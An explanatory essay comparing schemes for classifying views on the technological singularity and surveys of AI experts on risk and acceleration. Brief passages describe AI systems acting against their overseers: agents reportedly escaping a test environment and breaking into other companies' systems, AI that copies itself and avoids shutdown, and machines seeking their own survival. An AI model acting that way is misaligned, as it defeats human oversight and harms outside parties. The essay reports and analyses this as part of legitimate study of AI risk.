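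In *Prevail*, the chapter on Lanier, Garreau describes Kurzweil, Joy and Lanier as a triangle, because Lanier's view does not lie halfway between the other two. Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that people probably can't stop these technologies by wishing them away, and with Joy that they could be deadly. But he denies that exponential progress in technology must produce exponential change in society. Chips get cheaper at a measurable rate, but nobody has a unit for creativity or for the sophistication of the United States Constitution. He would judge progress by how well people understand one another. He sees a gradual rise from speech to writing to drama to shared virtual worlds, and adds, "I am not saying it's accelerating." But if nobody can measure such things, he can't show that the rise is gradual either, though he calls it demonstrable.

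Prevail does not fit any of the four stances. Lanier can agree that computing will accelerate dramatically, but he thinks whether the result is good depends on choices people have not yet made. More research would not settle those choices, so his position differs from uncertainty about the evidence. He doubts the Singularity, but calling him a skeptic would be misleading because he expects radical change in human nature and looks forward to it.

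Thompson (2007) points out in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* that Garreau's Heaven and Hell scenarios both treat the future as predetermined. That suits Kurzweil, who compared technological progress to a gas with predictable overall behavior, but not Joy, who thought people could still change course. Garreau's early signs of Prevail include researchers voluntarily abandoning dangerous topics and turning down money for them, which is what Joy had asked for. Garreau nonetheless placed Joy under Hell, the outcome he feared, although Joy had also proposed a way to reach Prevail.

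Some of Garreau's other signs of Prevail have nothing to do with human choice, such as Moore's law running into physical limits and software failing to keep up with hardware. Garreau has therefore combined two different reasons for doubting Heaven and Hell, that people might control technology and that technology might stall.

Nick Bostrom, who reviewed the book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, complained that its scenarios were not carefully separated. Besides the main three, Garreau describes a Curve Scenario, in which information technology keeps improving exponentially and speeds up neighboring fields, and a Singularity Scenario, in which greater-than-human intelligence arrives before 2030. Either could presumably lead to Heaven or Hell. Bostrom also thought Hell mixed different worries. The label "pessimist" covers both Joy, who feared for human survival, and Leon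 Kass, then chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, who feared that the pursuit of technological mastery would undermine human dignity. Kass might be alarmed by a drug that let everyone live to 200, even though it threatened no one's life.

Garreau defines his "Prevail" scenario as one in which people succeed in slowing the changes they dislike and speeding up the ones they want. He has no scenario in which people control technology and use it badly. Thompson, a professor of religion, thought human decisions were too self-centered to justify Garreau's confidence, and suggested a chapter called "Flounder" to balance "Prevail". Garreau accepted that his interest in "Prevail" might mark him as an optimist.

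### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky classified arguments instead of outcomes. In a September post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he complained that people were mashing three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". For each school, he described a core claim and a bolder version of it.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
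| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, Smart and, with a question mark, Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one would do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
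| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims are logically separate. If a drug made everyone far more intelligent, but even then no one could ever find a better drug, the future might be very strange, as the event-horizon school expects, but there would be no intelligence explosion. The claims also support one another, because faster technological progress makes it more likely that someone will find a way to improve intelligence, and better minds would then speed up technological progress.

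The strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Suppose this AI arrives in 2045 and computing power doubles every eighteen months. A believer in smooth curves expects 36 more doublings by 2099. A believer in the strong intelligence explosion expects the new minds to speed up their own development. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all 36 will be complete by 2048 unless physical limits prevent it. A believer in the strong event horizon says nobody can know either way.

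The conflict between the last two schools is less clear. They contradict each other only if the future is absolutely unpredictable, since nobody could then predict that machines will keep improving until they reach physical limits. A person who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, and in the same way someone could expect an explosion without claiming to know what the resulting minds would do.

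Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average. If each improvement in intelligence triggers 1.1 others of similar size, the fiftieth round contains about 107 improvements for every one in the first. If each triggers only 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total for every one in the first round. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests the figure might fall below one, but neither he nor Yudkowsky has measured it directly.

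Yudkowsky thought a school of thought needed premises that lead to a conclusion. He rejected an older definition of the Singularity, as the moment when technology develops fastest before slowing down, because nothing seemed to follow from it. Optimism and pessimism fail this test too, and we can't tell from the label "optimist" which evidence would change a person's mind. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were both optimists, but proof that Moore's law was about to end would have weakened Kurzweil's case much more.

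His scheme doesn't cover whether the Singularity would be good, and it has no school for skeptics. He does describe a "dreaded fourth meaning", the idea that a bunch of nerds has invented a religion, but he treats it as a misunderstanding rather than a position worth answering.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, credits Bostrom with noticing Yudkowsky's three schools earlier, in 1998. Sandberg also found nine meanings of "technological singularity" and named proponents for most.

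| Meaning | What happens | Examples of proponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the next technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than people appear | Singularity Institute |
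| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organization replaces the old one | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings rewards, then a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflection point | Growth passes its fastest moment and slows | Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any |

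Modis is a skeptic under the four stances, but Sandberg lists him as a proponent of one kind of singularity. The two classifications are consistent because Modis expects growth to slow, and some writers used "singularity" for the moment when the slowing begins. Sandberg also notes that Vinge's 1993 essay combined several meanings of the term.

Sandberg then reviewed mathematical models of these processes. One of them, which he calls linear takeover, has no acceleration. If human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale while machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, machines match people in year 18 and reach double the human level in year 38. This might surprise people, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. Someone who expects this future would have to answer "no" when asked whether technological change will accelerate dramatically.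 The four-stance scheme would group this person with the skeptics, even though they expect superhuman machines within two decades.

Sandberg found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in many of the other models. A simple version is dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge, g is a growth rate and φ describes how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1 and X starts at 1, X becomes infinite after 1/(g(φ − 1)) years. With g at 5 percent, that takes 20 years if φ is 2, 200 years if φ is 1.1, and 2,000 years if φ is 1.01. Sandberg is right about the general pattern, but two people who accept increasing returns could still disagree by many centuries about when growth would become radical.

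Some economists had rejected values of φ above 1 because they lead to infinite results. Sandberg did not expect anything to become infinite either, but he replied that a model can describe growth well for a time and then stop applying, as Newton's theory of gravity does near its own infinities. An infinite result may indicate that some other process will take over.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, modeled what happens once machines reach nearly human ability and join the community of computer scientists. In his model, spending on AI buys more machine researchers, who make computers improve faster. With the spending rate set at 1, growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes about 21 and a half years, less than five times as long. This result depends on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers halves the time computers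 take to double in power. Later findings on semiconductors by Bloom and his colleagues make that assumption doubtful.

Sandberg thought historical data could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because those processes may not have begun yet. Such data could test claims about trends already under way, though he warned that people remember recent events better and tend to choose data that fit their expectations. One author used five data points to derive a formula, converging on 2053, for the dates of humanity's next great shifts in thinking.

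### Machine minds, enhanced people and unfriendly AI

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, has separate parts on superintelligent machines, concerns about them, superintelligent posthumans, and skepticism. The distinction between machines and posthumans matters because someone might welcome technology that makes people more intelligent but fear independent machines. Vinge leaned this way, and a single label for his attitude to "the Singularity" would hide his preference.

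The skeptics in the collection raised different objections. The book's website tagged both Chaisson (2012) and Modis as skeptics. Chaisson accepts accelerating change but doubts that the next leap is special, while Modis argued that every real exponential is part of an S-curve. He estimated that the gap between the two curves becomes hard to overlook at about 13 percent of the S-curve's ceiling, where they differ by 15 percent. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord compared belief in the Singularity to religious faith because they found no rational argument or observation to support it. Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland argued that the promise of immortality as software has much the same philosophical problems as belief in an afterlife. Neither of these last two criticisms implies that acceleration will not happen.

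In December of that year the philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, proposed three scales instead of types. On the first, a person may expect no human-level AI, human-level AI only, AI above human level, or a full intelligence explosion. The second runs from friendly to unfriendly AI. The third concerns whether people can avoid unfriendly AI, and it has four positions:

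- Unfriendly AI is unavoidable and will be able to get what it wants.
- Unfriendly AI is unavoidable, but people can contain it.
- People can avoid unfriendly AI by building friendly AI, which Danaher calls "AI-husbandry".
- People can avoid building either kind.

These scales distinguish two kinds of optimist. One expects greater intelligence to bring better moral beliefs and behavior, and so wants to develop AI as quickly as possible. The other thinks superhuman AI would probably be unfriendly by default but that careful builders could make it friendly. Both expect a good result, but they would give nearly opposite advice to a laboratory that wanted to skip a year of safety work. Danaher put Kurzweil with those who favor husbandry.

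Danaher's scales do not measure speed, which is the main issue for someone asking whether change will accelerate dramatically. His definition of an intelligence explosion requires each machine to build a more intelligent one, up to some limit, but each could take a century to do so. He thought the date didn't matter much, because a probable event with large consequences is worth thinking about even if it is a thousand years away.

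Danaher's own views are a good test of the four labels, because he sounds uncertain but gives estimates closer to a pessimist's. When he asked himself what he thought, he answered, "Honestly, I have no idea." He then put the probability of superhuman AI at about 75 percent, thought it more likely than not to have goals opposed to people's, and saw no good way to avoid it. The first two judgments together imply at least a 37.5 percent chance of unfriendly superhuman AI.

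### O'Neil's quadrants and Alexander's reply

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of automated decision-making, drew a two-by-two chart in "Know Thy Futurist", published by Boston Review in October 2017. One axis shows how strongly people believe in a singularity, and the other shows how worried they are about the future.

| | Not worried | Worried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Believe in a singularity** | Kurzweil, supporters of floating libertarian cities, seekers of eternal life | Yudkowsky, some effective altruists, Elon Musk (as an imperfect fit) |
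| **Do not believe in one** | Technology promoters and corporate futurists | O'Neil and other critics of present-day algorithms |

O'Neil's chart separates people who would all count as skeptics under the four stances. A corporate speaker who promises that new gadgets will solve everything and a critic who expects those gadgets to deepen inequality may both doubt the Singularity but agree on little else. O'Neil's own worries did not depend on technology accelerating, because they were about software already in use, such as personality tests that reject qualified job applicants and risk scores that lead judges to impose longer sentences.

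"Worried" means different things in different rows of her classification, though. Yudkowsky worries about what superhuman machines will do, while O'Neil worries about what ordinary programs are doing now. A single axis can't represent someone who is calm about the first but alarmed by the second. O'Neil also describes the groups largely by their wealth, race and sex. She says she wants to understand people's motives and backgrounds, "however unscientifically", before a political struggle over whose vision of the future should win.

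The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the essay in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. His main complaint was that O'Neil never argues about whether a singularity will happen. He is right, and the omission is serious because the essay uses belief in a singularity as one of its axes. But he goes too far when he writes that she gives no argument about whether the future will be good or bad. Her examples from hiring and sentencing are evidence that automated decisions can harm people who are already disadvantaged, and she expects more such harm.

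Alexander also accused O'Neil of misunderstanding the Singularity, because better medicine and longer lives do not require one. He is right about those examples, but his own definition also has problems. He defines the Singularity as a point where the rate of progress becomes nearly infinite and nobody can predict what comes next, which combines two of the meanings Sandberg had separated. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible.

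Alexander had good evidence that the groups overlap. People mainly interested in long-term AI risk organized the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, but they invited experts on algorithmic bias, and by his account every participant signed principles calling for work on both problems. Jed McCaleb, who founded a Bitcoin exchange, gave $500,000 to Yudkowsky's institute, although O'Neil associates Bitcoin with technology promoters who don't discuss the Singularity. These examples undermine O'Neil's picture of hostile camps, but they don't show that the chart is wrong, because a person who worries about both biased software and superintelligence still belongs in the quadrant for worried believers.

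Alexander's example of a misplaced person is weaker. He notes that O'Neil said Musk "probably belongs" with the unworried believers despite his warnings about AI, but leaves out that she put Musk with the worried ones. Her remark does support his larger complaint, since she nearly moved Musk because he was rich and powerful, and neither axis measures wealth.

*Defense against discourse* explains why O'Neil and Alexander seemed to talk past each other. It interprets O'Neil as treating the futurists' arguments as a way to build a coalition, so she sees little point in asking whether they are true. Her approach can help explain why a company funds a particular forecast, but anyone who wants to know whether to prepare for superhuman AI needs an answer to Alexander's question of whether the arguments are true.

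A commenter on mathbabe's *Essays* (2017), where O'Neil announced the essay, suggested a three-dimensional scheme by Richard Landes, a historian of movements that expect the world to be transformed. Its axes run from catastrophe to transformation, from active to passive, and from hierarchical movements to popular ones. The second axis would bring back the question of human control, which Garreau had raised. Yudkowsky would fall on the active side because he tries to influence the outcome.

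### Newer distinctions

Fisher and Severini hold that we must ask whether artificial general intelligence would transform society before asking other questions about the transformation. Their question resembles the first question behind the four stances, but a technology can transform society without speeding up later changes. Electric light and refrigeration changed nearly every home, but it is debatable whether they sped up invention.

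*Three types of intelligence explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organization Forethought, classifies intelligence explosions by what the machines improve. The narrowest type involves only software, the second adds better chip technology, and the "full-stack" type also adds chip production. The paper classifies processes rather than people's positions, but the type of explosion bears on whether the result would be good. Forethought expects a full-stack explosion to spread power more broadly across industry. Someone might therefore be hopeful about a full-stack explosion but fear one confined to software, which could leave far more power with the company that owned it. An optimist and a pessimist might agree about both cases and differ only over which is more likely.

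### Five people in each scheme

The table below shows where five people fall in each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the scheme's criteria, and the other placements came with the scheme. Yudkowsky's inferred placements are based on the views he published in 2025. A dash means the placement is unclear. Vinge has several dashes because his hopes depended on how quickly the change came and whether people or machines became more intelligent.

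| Scheme | Kurzweil | Joy | Vinge | Yudkowsky | Horgan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four stances | Optimist* | Pessimist | – | Pessimist* | Skeptic* |
| Garreau's scenarios (2005) | Heaven | Hell | – | Hell* | – |
| Yudkowsky's schools (2007) | Accelerating change | Accelerating change* | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion | – |
| Sandberg's meanings (2010) | Accelerating change | Accelerating change* | Prediction horizon | Intelligence explosion | – |
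| Parts of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) | Posthuman superintelligence* | – | Machine or posthuman superintelligence* | Concerns about machine superintelligence* | Skepticism* |
| Danaher's third scale (2012) | Build friendly AI | Build neither kind* | – | Build neither kind* | – |
| O'Neil's quadrants (2017) | Believes, not worried | Believes, worried* | – | Believes, worried | Does not believe, worried* |

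## Do people's actual views fall into these groups?

If the four stances describe real groups, a person's answer to one question about the future should help us predict their other answers. For example, people who expect superhuman machines to do good should rarely worry about extinction, and those who do worry about it should want progress to slow down. Since 2016, researchers have put such questions to thousands of AI specialists and to smaller panels of forecasters. Almost all the questions were about AI, so the answers are little evidence of people's views on technology in general.

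### Optimists who allow for extinction

The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The survey received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the working addresses contacted. How the answers relate to one another still matters, although the forecasts themselves are now mostly of historical interest.

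For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as extinction). About 68 percent were net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

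The labels are still somewhat informative. Across the whole sample, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The figure was 48 percent among net optimists, which implies about 78 percent among everyone else. Knowing whether someone is a net optimist therefore helps predict how likely they think an extremely bad outcome is, but the prediction will often be wrong.

This question can't identify skeptics, because respondents had to assume that the machines exist. Other questions in the survey address the skeptics' doubts more directly. One described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. In other questions, respondents estimated what would happen two and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence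 arrived.

| Claim | Median answer in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% |
| Technological progress worldwide is dramatically faster after 2 years | 20% |
| Technological progress worldwide is dramatically faster after 30 years | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people after 2 years | 10% |
| Machines are vastly better than people after 30 years | 60% |

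The typical respondent looks like a skeptic when asked about two years and a believer when asked about thirty. The median respondent gave the five-year argument roughly even odds of being right, which the four-stance scheme would have to classify as uncertainty. These medians barely changed between 2016 and 2023, even though respondents came to expect the machines much sooner. The survey's questions about worldwide progress come closest to Kurzweil's claim, but they ask only what would follow if the machines existed.

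Grace and colleagues also asked people whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and most said it had. These people were reporting accelerating change directly, but they had typically worked in the area for five years, during a boom. Their answers don't show whether progress in medicine or transport is speeding up.

### How much depends on the wording

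In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the average forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away on average, while people who estimated the chance for given years put it 34 years away. If "skeptic" means someone who expects no such machines this century, the same group could be classified as skeptics by the occupation date but not by the task date.

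The answers about extinction are inconsistent in a more basic way. AI Impacts asked one random group for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It asked another for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the second group gave higher estimates, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Its median was 10 percent and its mean was 19.4 percent, compared with 5 percent and 16.2 percent in the first group.

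Newspapers mostly left out such difficulties. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that all made the same basic claim, that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was a median, so it didn't show how widely the answers varied, and the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

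### The round published in 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It kept 1,580 for analysis after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
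| --- | --- | --- |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better | 2116 | 2098 |
| Chance of extinction or similar loss of power, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar loss of power, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Would feel most hopeful with faster AI progress | 38% | 34% |
| Would feel most hopeful with slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |

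The median chance of disaster doubled, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. He also describes a chart of expert estimates from 2022, in which the estimates are spread about evenly between 0.1 and 100 percent on a scale where each step multiplies the risk. Estimates spread this way have no gap that would separate pessimists from everyone else.

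Fear of disaster and a wish to slow down also overlap less than the word "pessimist" implies. When AI Impacts combined its three questions about extinction, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, but only 34 percent said slower progress would make them most hopeful. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 17 percent of researchers saw that much risk and still did not prefer to slow down. Fear of careless rivals is a poor explanation if AI Impacts kept its 2023 wording, which told people to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. Some may have thought that delay would do more harm than good, or that time alone would not make the machines safer.

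Many respondents worried more about harms that don't depend on AI progress accelerating. Portfolio reports that 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A person can think extinction quite possible and still worry most about deepfakes, much as O'Neil worried about hiring software.

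### Who chooses to answer

Nine in ten people did not reply in 2024, so the answers might come disproportionately from the worried or the enthusiastic. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing the survey vaguely in its invitations and paying $50 for a response, and it found no sign of a large bias. But it thinks the leading companies are underrepresented, because their researchers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

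People who gather to hear about a danger answer quite differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University with a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. The organizers had changed the wording slightly and two years had passed, but most of the difference probably comes from who attended, so a survey of that audience alone would make pessimism look like the normal view.

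Survey results also depend on whether the respondents are experts or members of the public. The Pew Research Center found in 2025, as Portfolio notes, that 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A survey of one profession therefore cannot show how common the four stances are among people in general.

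### Two groups who argued for two months

A 2022 tournament exposed a large gap between specialists and general forecasters over the danger from AI. In response, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 22 people who already disagreed. It published the study in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the participants as "generalist forecasters and domain experts".

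The institute put eleven people in a "concerned" group and eleven in a "skeptical" one. The concerned group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, and two were specialists. Both groups read background material, argued online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

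| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before discussion | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, after discussion | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The concerned group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that the disagreement could not be due to a lack of information or of contact with the other side, because weeks of both would then have changed people's views more. The best question the participants found for resolving the disagreement was whether, by 2030, an outside evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.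 They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point.

The groups also largely agreed about the next few years and disagreed mostly about what would come later. The skeptics thought change would be slow enough for people to notice trouble and respond, which is roughly what Brown and Duguid had told Joy. The skeptics also treated extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was obviously dangerous, and wanted strong evidence that it would be safe.

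The institute's skeptics were as sure as the other group that machines would overtake people this century. They doubted only that this would lead to catastrophe by 2100, so they are not skeptics in the sense of the four stances. Over a thousand years, they saw a 30 percent chance of severe harm, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Some may also doubt dramatic acceleration, if they expect something like Sandberg's linear takeover, but we can't tell from the word "skeptical".

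This study also does not show that opinion naturally divides in two. The institute chose participants because they disagreed sharply, so it was bound to find two groups.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026. It sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence, defining it as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that it would happen, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

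Most of the skeptics in 2023 were superforecasters, and the label described their views on danger. In 2026, superforecasters expected the machines slightly earlier than the experts did. They had not necessarily changed sides, because the 2026 question was about dates.

Some of the panel's other results are harder to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks, and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. That leaves 49 percent for something in between, so the average expert would count as uncertain under any rule that requires one outcome to exceed 50 percent. But a commenter objected that the institute had misreported the answers. The question had asked what share of the panel would pick each description at the end of 2030, not how likely each was. Someone sure that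 progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of their colleagues to call it rapid.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a clearer test of the belief in acceleration. Forecasters in a pilot study estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, and the forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Most of these people are skeptics by this test because they doubt that progress will triple in speed, but many might drop that doubt if they saw AI outperform researchers on such projects. A survey that recorded only their stance would not show what might change it.

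### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI safety researcher Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety, what objections they had and how they reacted to particular arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Even so, 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

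Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. Only 21 percent of his sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that differences in exposure explain part of the disagreement. The reverse is also possible, since someone who finds the danger absurd has little reason to read about it. The institute's skeptics spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their views, which suggests that education has a limited effect.

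Field's clusters are the best evidence here for real groups, but they don't match the four stances. They divide people by whether they think AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The four stances leave out control, which Garreau and Danaher had made central. A person who thinks AI is a controllable tool may be an optimist who expects it to transform the world or a skeptic who expects it to disappoint, while someone who thinks it is an uncontrollable agent may be horrified or may welcome it as humanity's successor, as Moravec did. Clustering can also divide a smooth spread of opinion, so finding two clusters does not mean that few experts hold views in between.

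Questions about "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause catastrophe, have a related weakness. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a range from 0 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky. An answer of zero could come from a skeptic who thinks superhuman machines will never exist or from an optimist who is certain they will be safe.

Field then interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed that AI might improve itself repeatedly, but those at universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Working at such a company may give people better evidence,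 or people who expect an explosion may be more likely to take a job there, and interviews with 25 people can't show which explanation is right.

### People who want to slow what they are building

Some well-known people fit more than one group. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is an optimist about what AI could do within a decade but a skeptic about a sudden Singularity. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he wrote that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. That tenfold acceleration is about the threshold AI Impacts used for an intelligence explosion. But he rejected the idea of a Singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, because experiments, factories and laws take time.

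On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for frontier AI companies to slow down. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Amodei also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate the models, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's coverage, titled *Bloomberg*.

He can call for slowing down without having become a pessimist. Suppose someone thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well at its present speed and an 88 percent chance if it arrives two years later. If a good outcome is worth a hundred years of benefits, the expected value is 80 years at the present speed and 0.88 × 98, or about 86 years, with the delay. An optimist who accepts these figures should want to slow down. The calculation ignores people who would die during those two years because a cure came too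 late, an objection Kurzweil would certainly raise. But it shows that we can't infer from someone's preference about speed whether they expect a good or a bad result.

Altman is at least as hard to place. In July he declared that the singularity was already under way. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration who was shaken by the breach, and quotes him as saying, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". He wanted society to have time to adapt to new capabilities, which is compatible with having high hopes for them.

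The largest group of such people signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 initial signatories, including Amodei, worked at companies that build frontier models. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as one of them. They urged the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

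The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An optimist can sign as a precaution, and a person who thinks the evidence is unsettled has even more reason to. Signing rules out only the view that there will never be anything to slow. OpenAI's statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was also conditional, saying that acceleration might at some point become so great that the world would need to pace it.

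The signatories' jobs are also a poor guide to their beliefs. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slow down. An employee who believes this can keep building AI while calling for an agreement that everyone slow down. Some employees have more personal reasons for continuing. In video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

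Researchers outside this circle also give mixed answers. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 people who had written about AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Almost 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least a dozen people must have given both answers. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop such work. With so few respondents, either share could easily be off by ten points.

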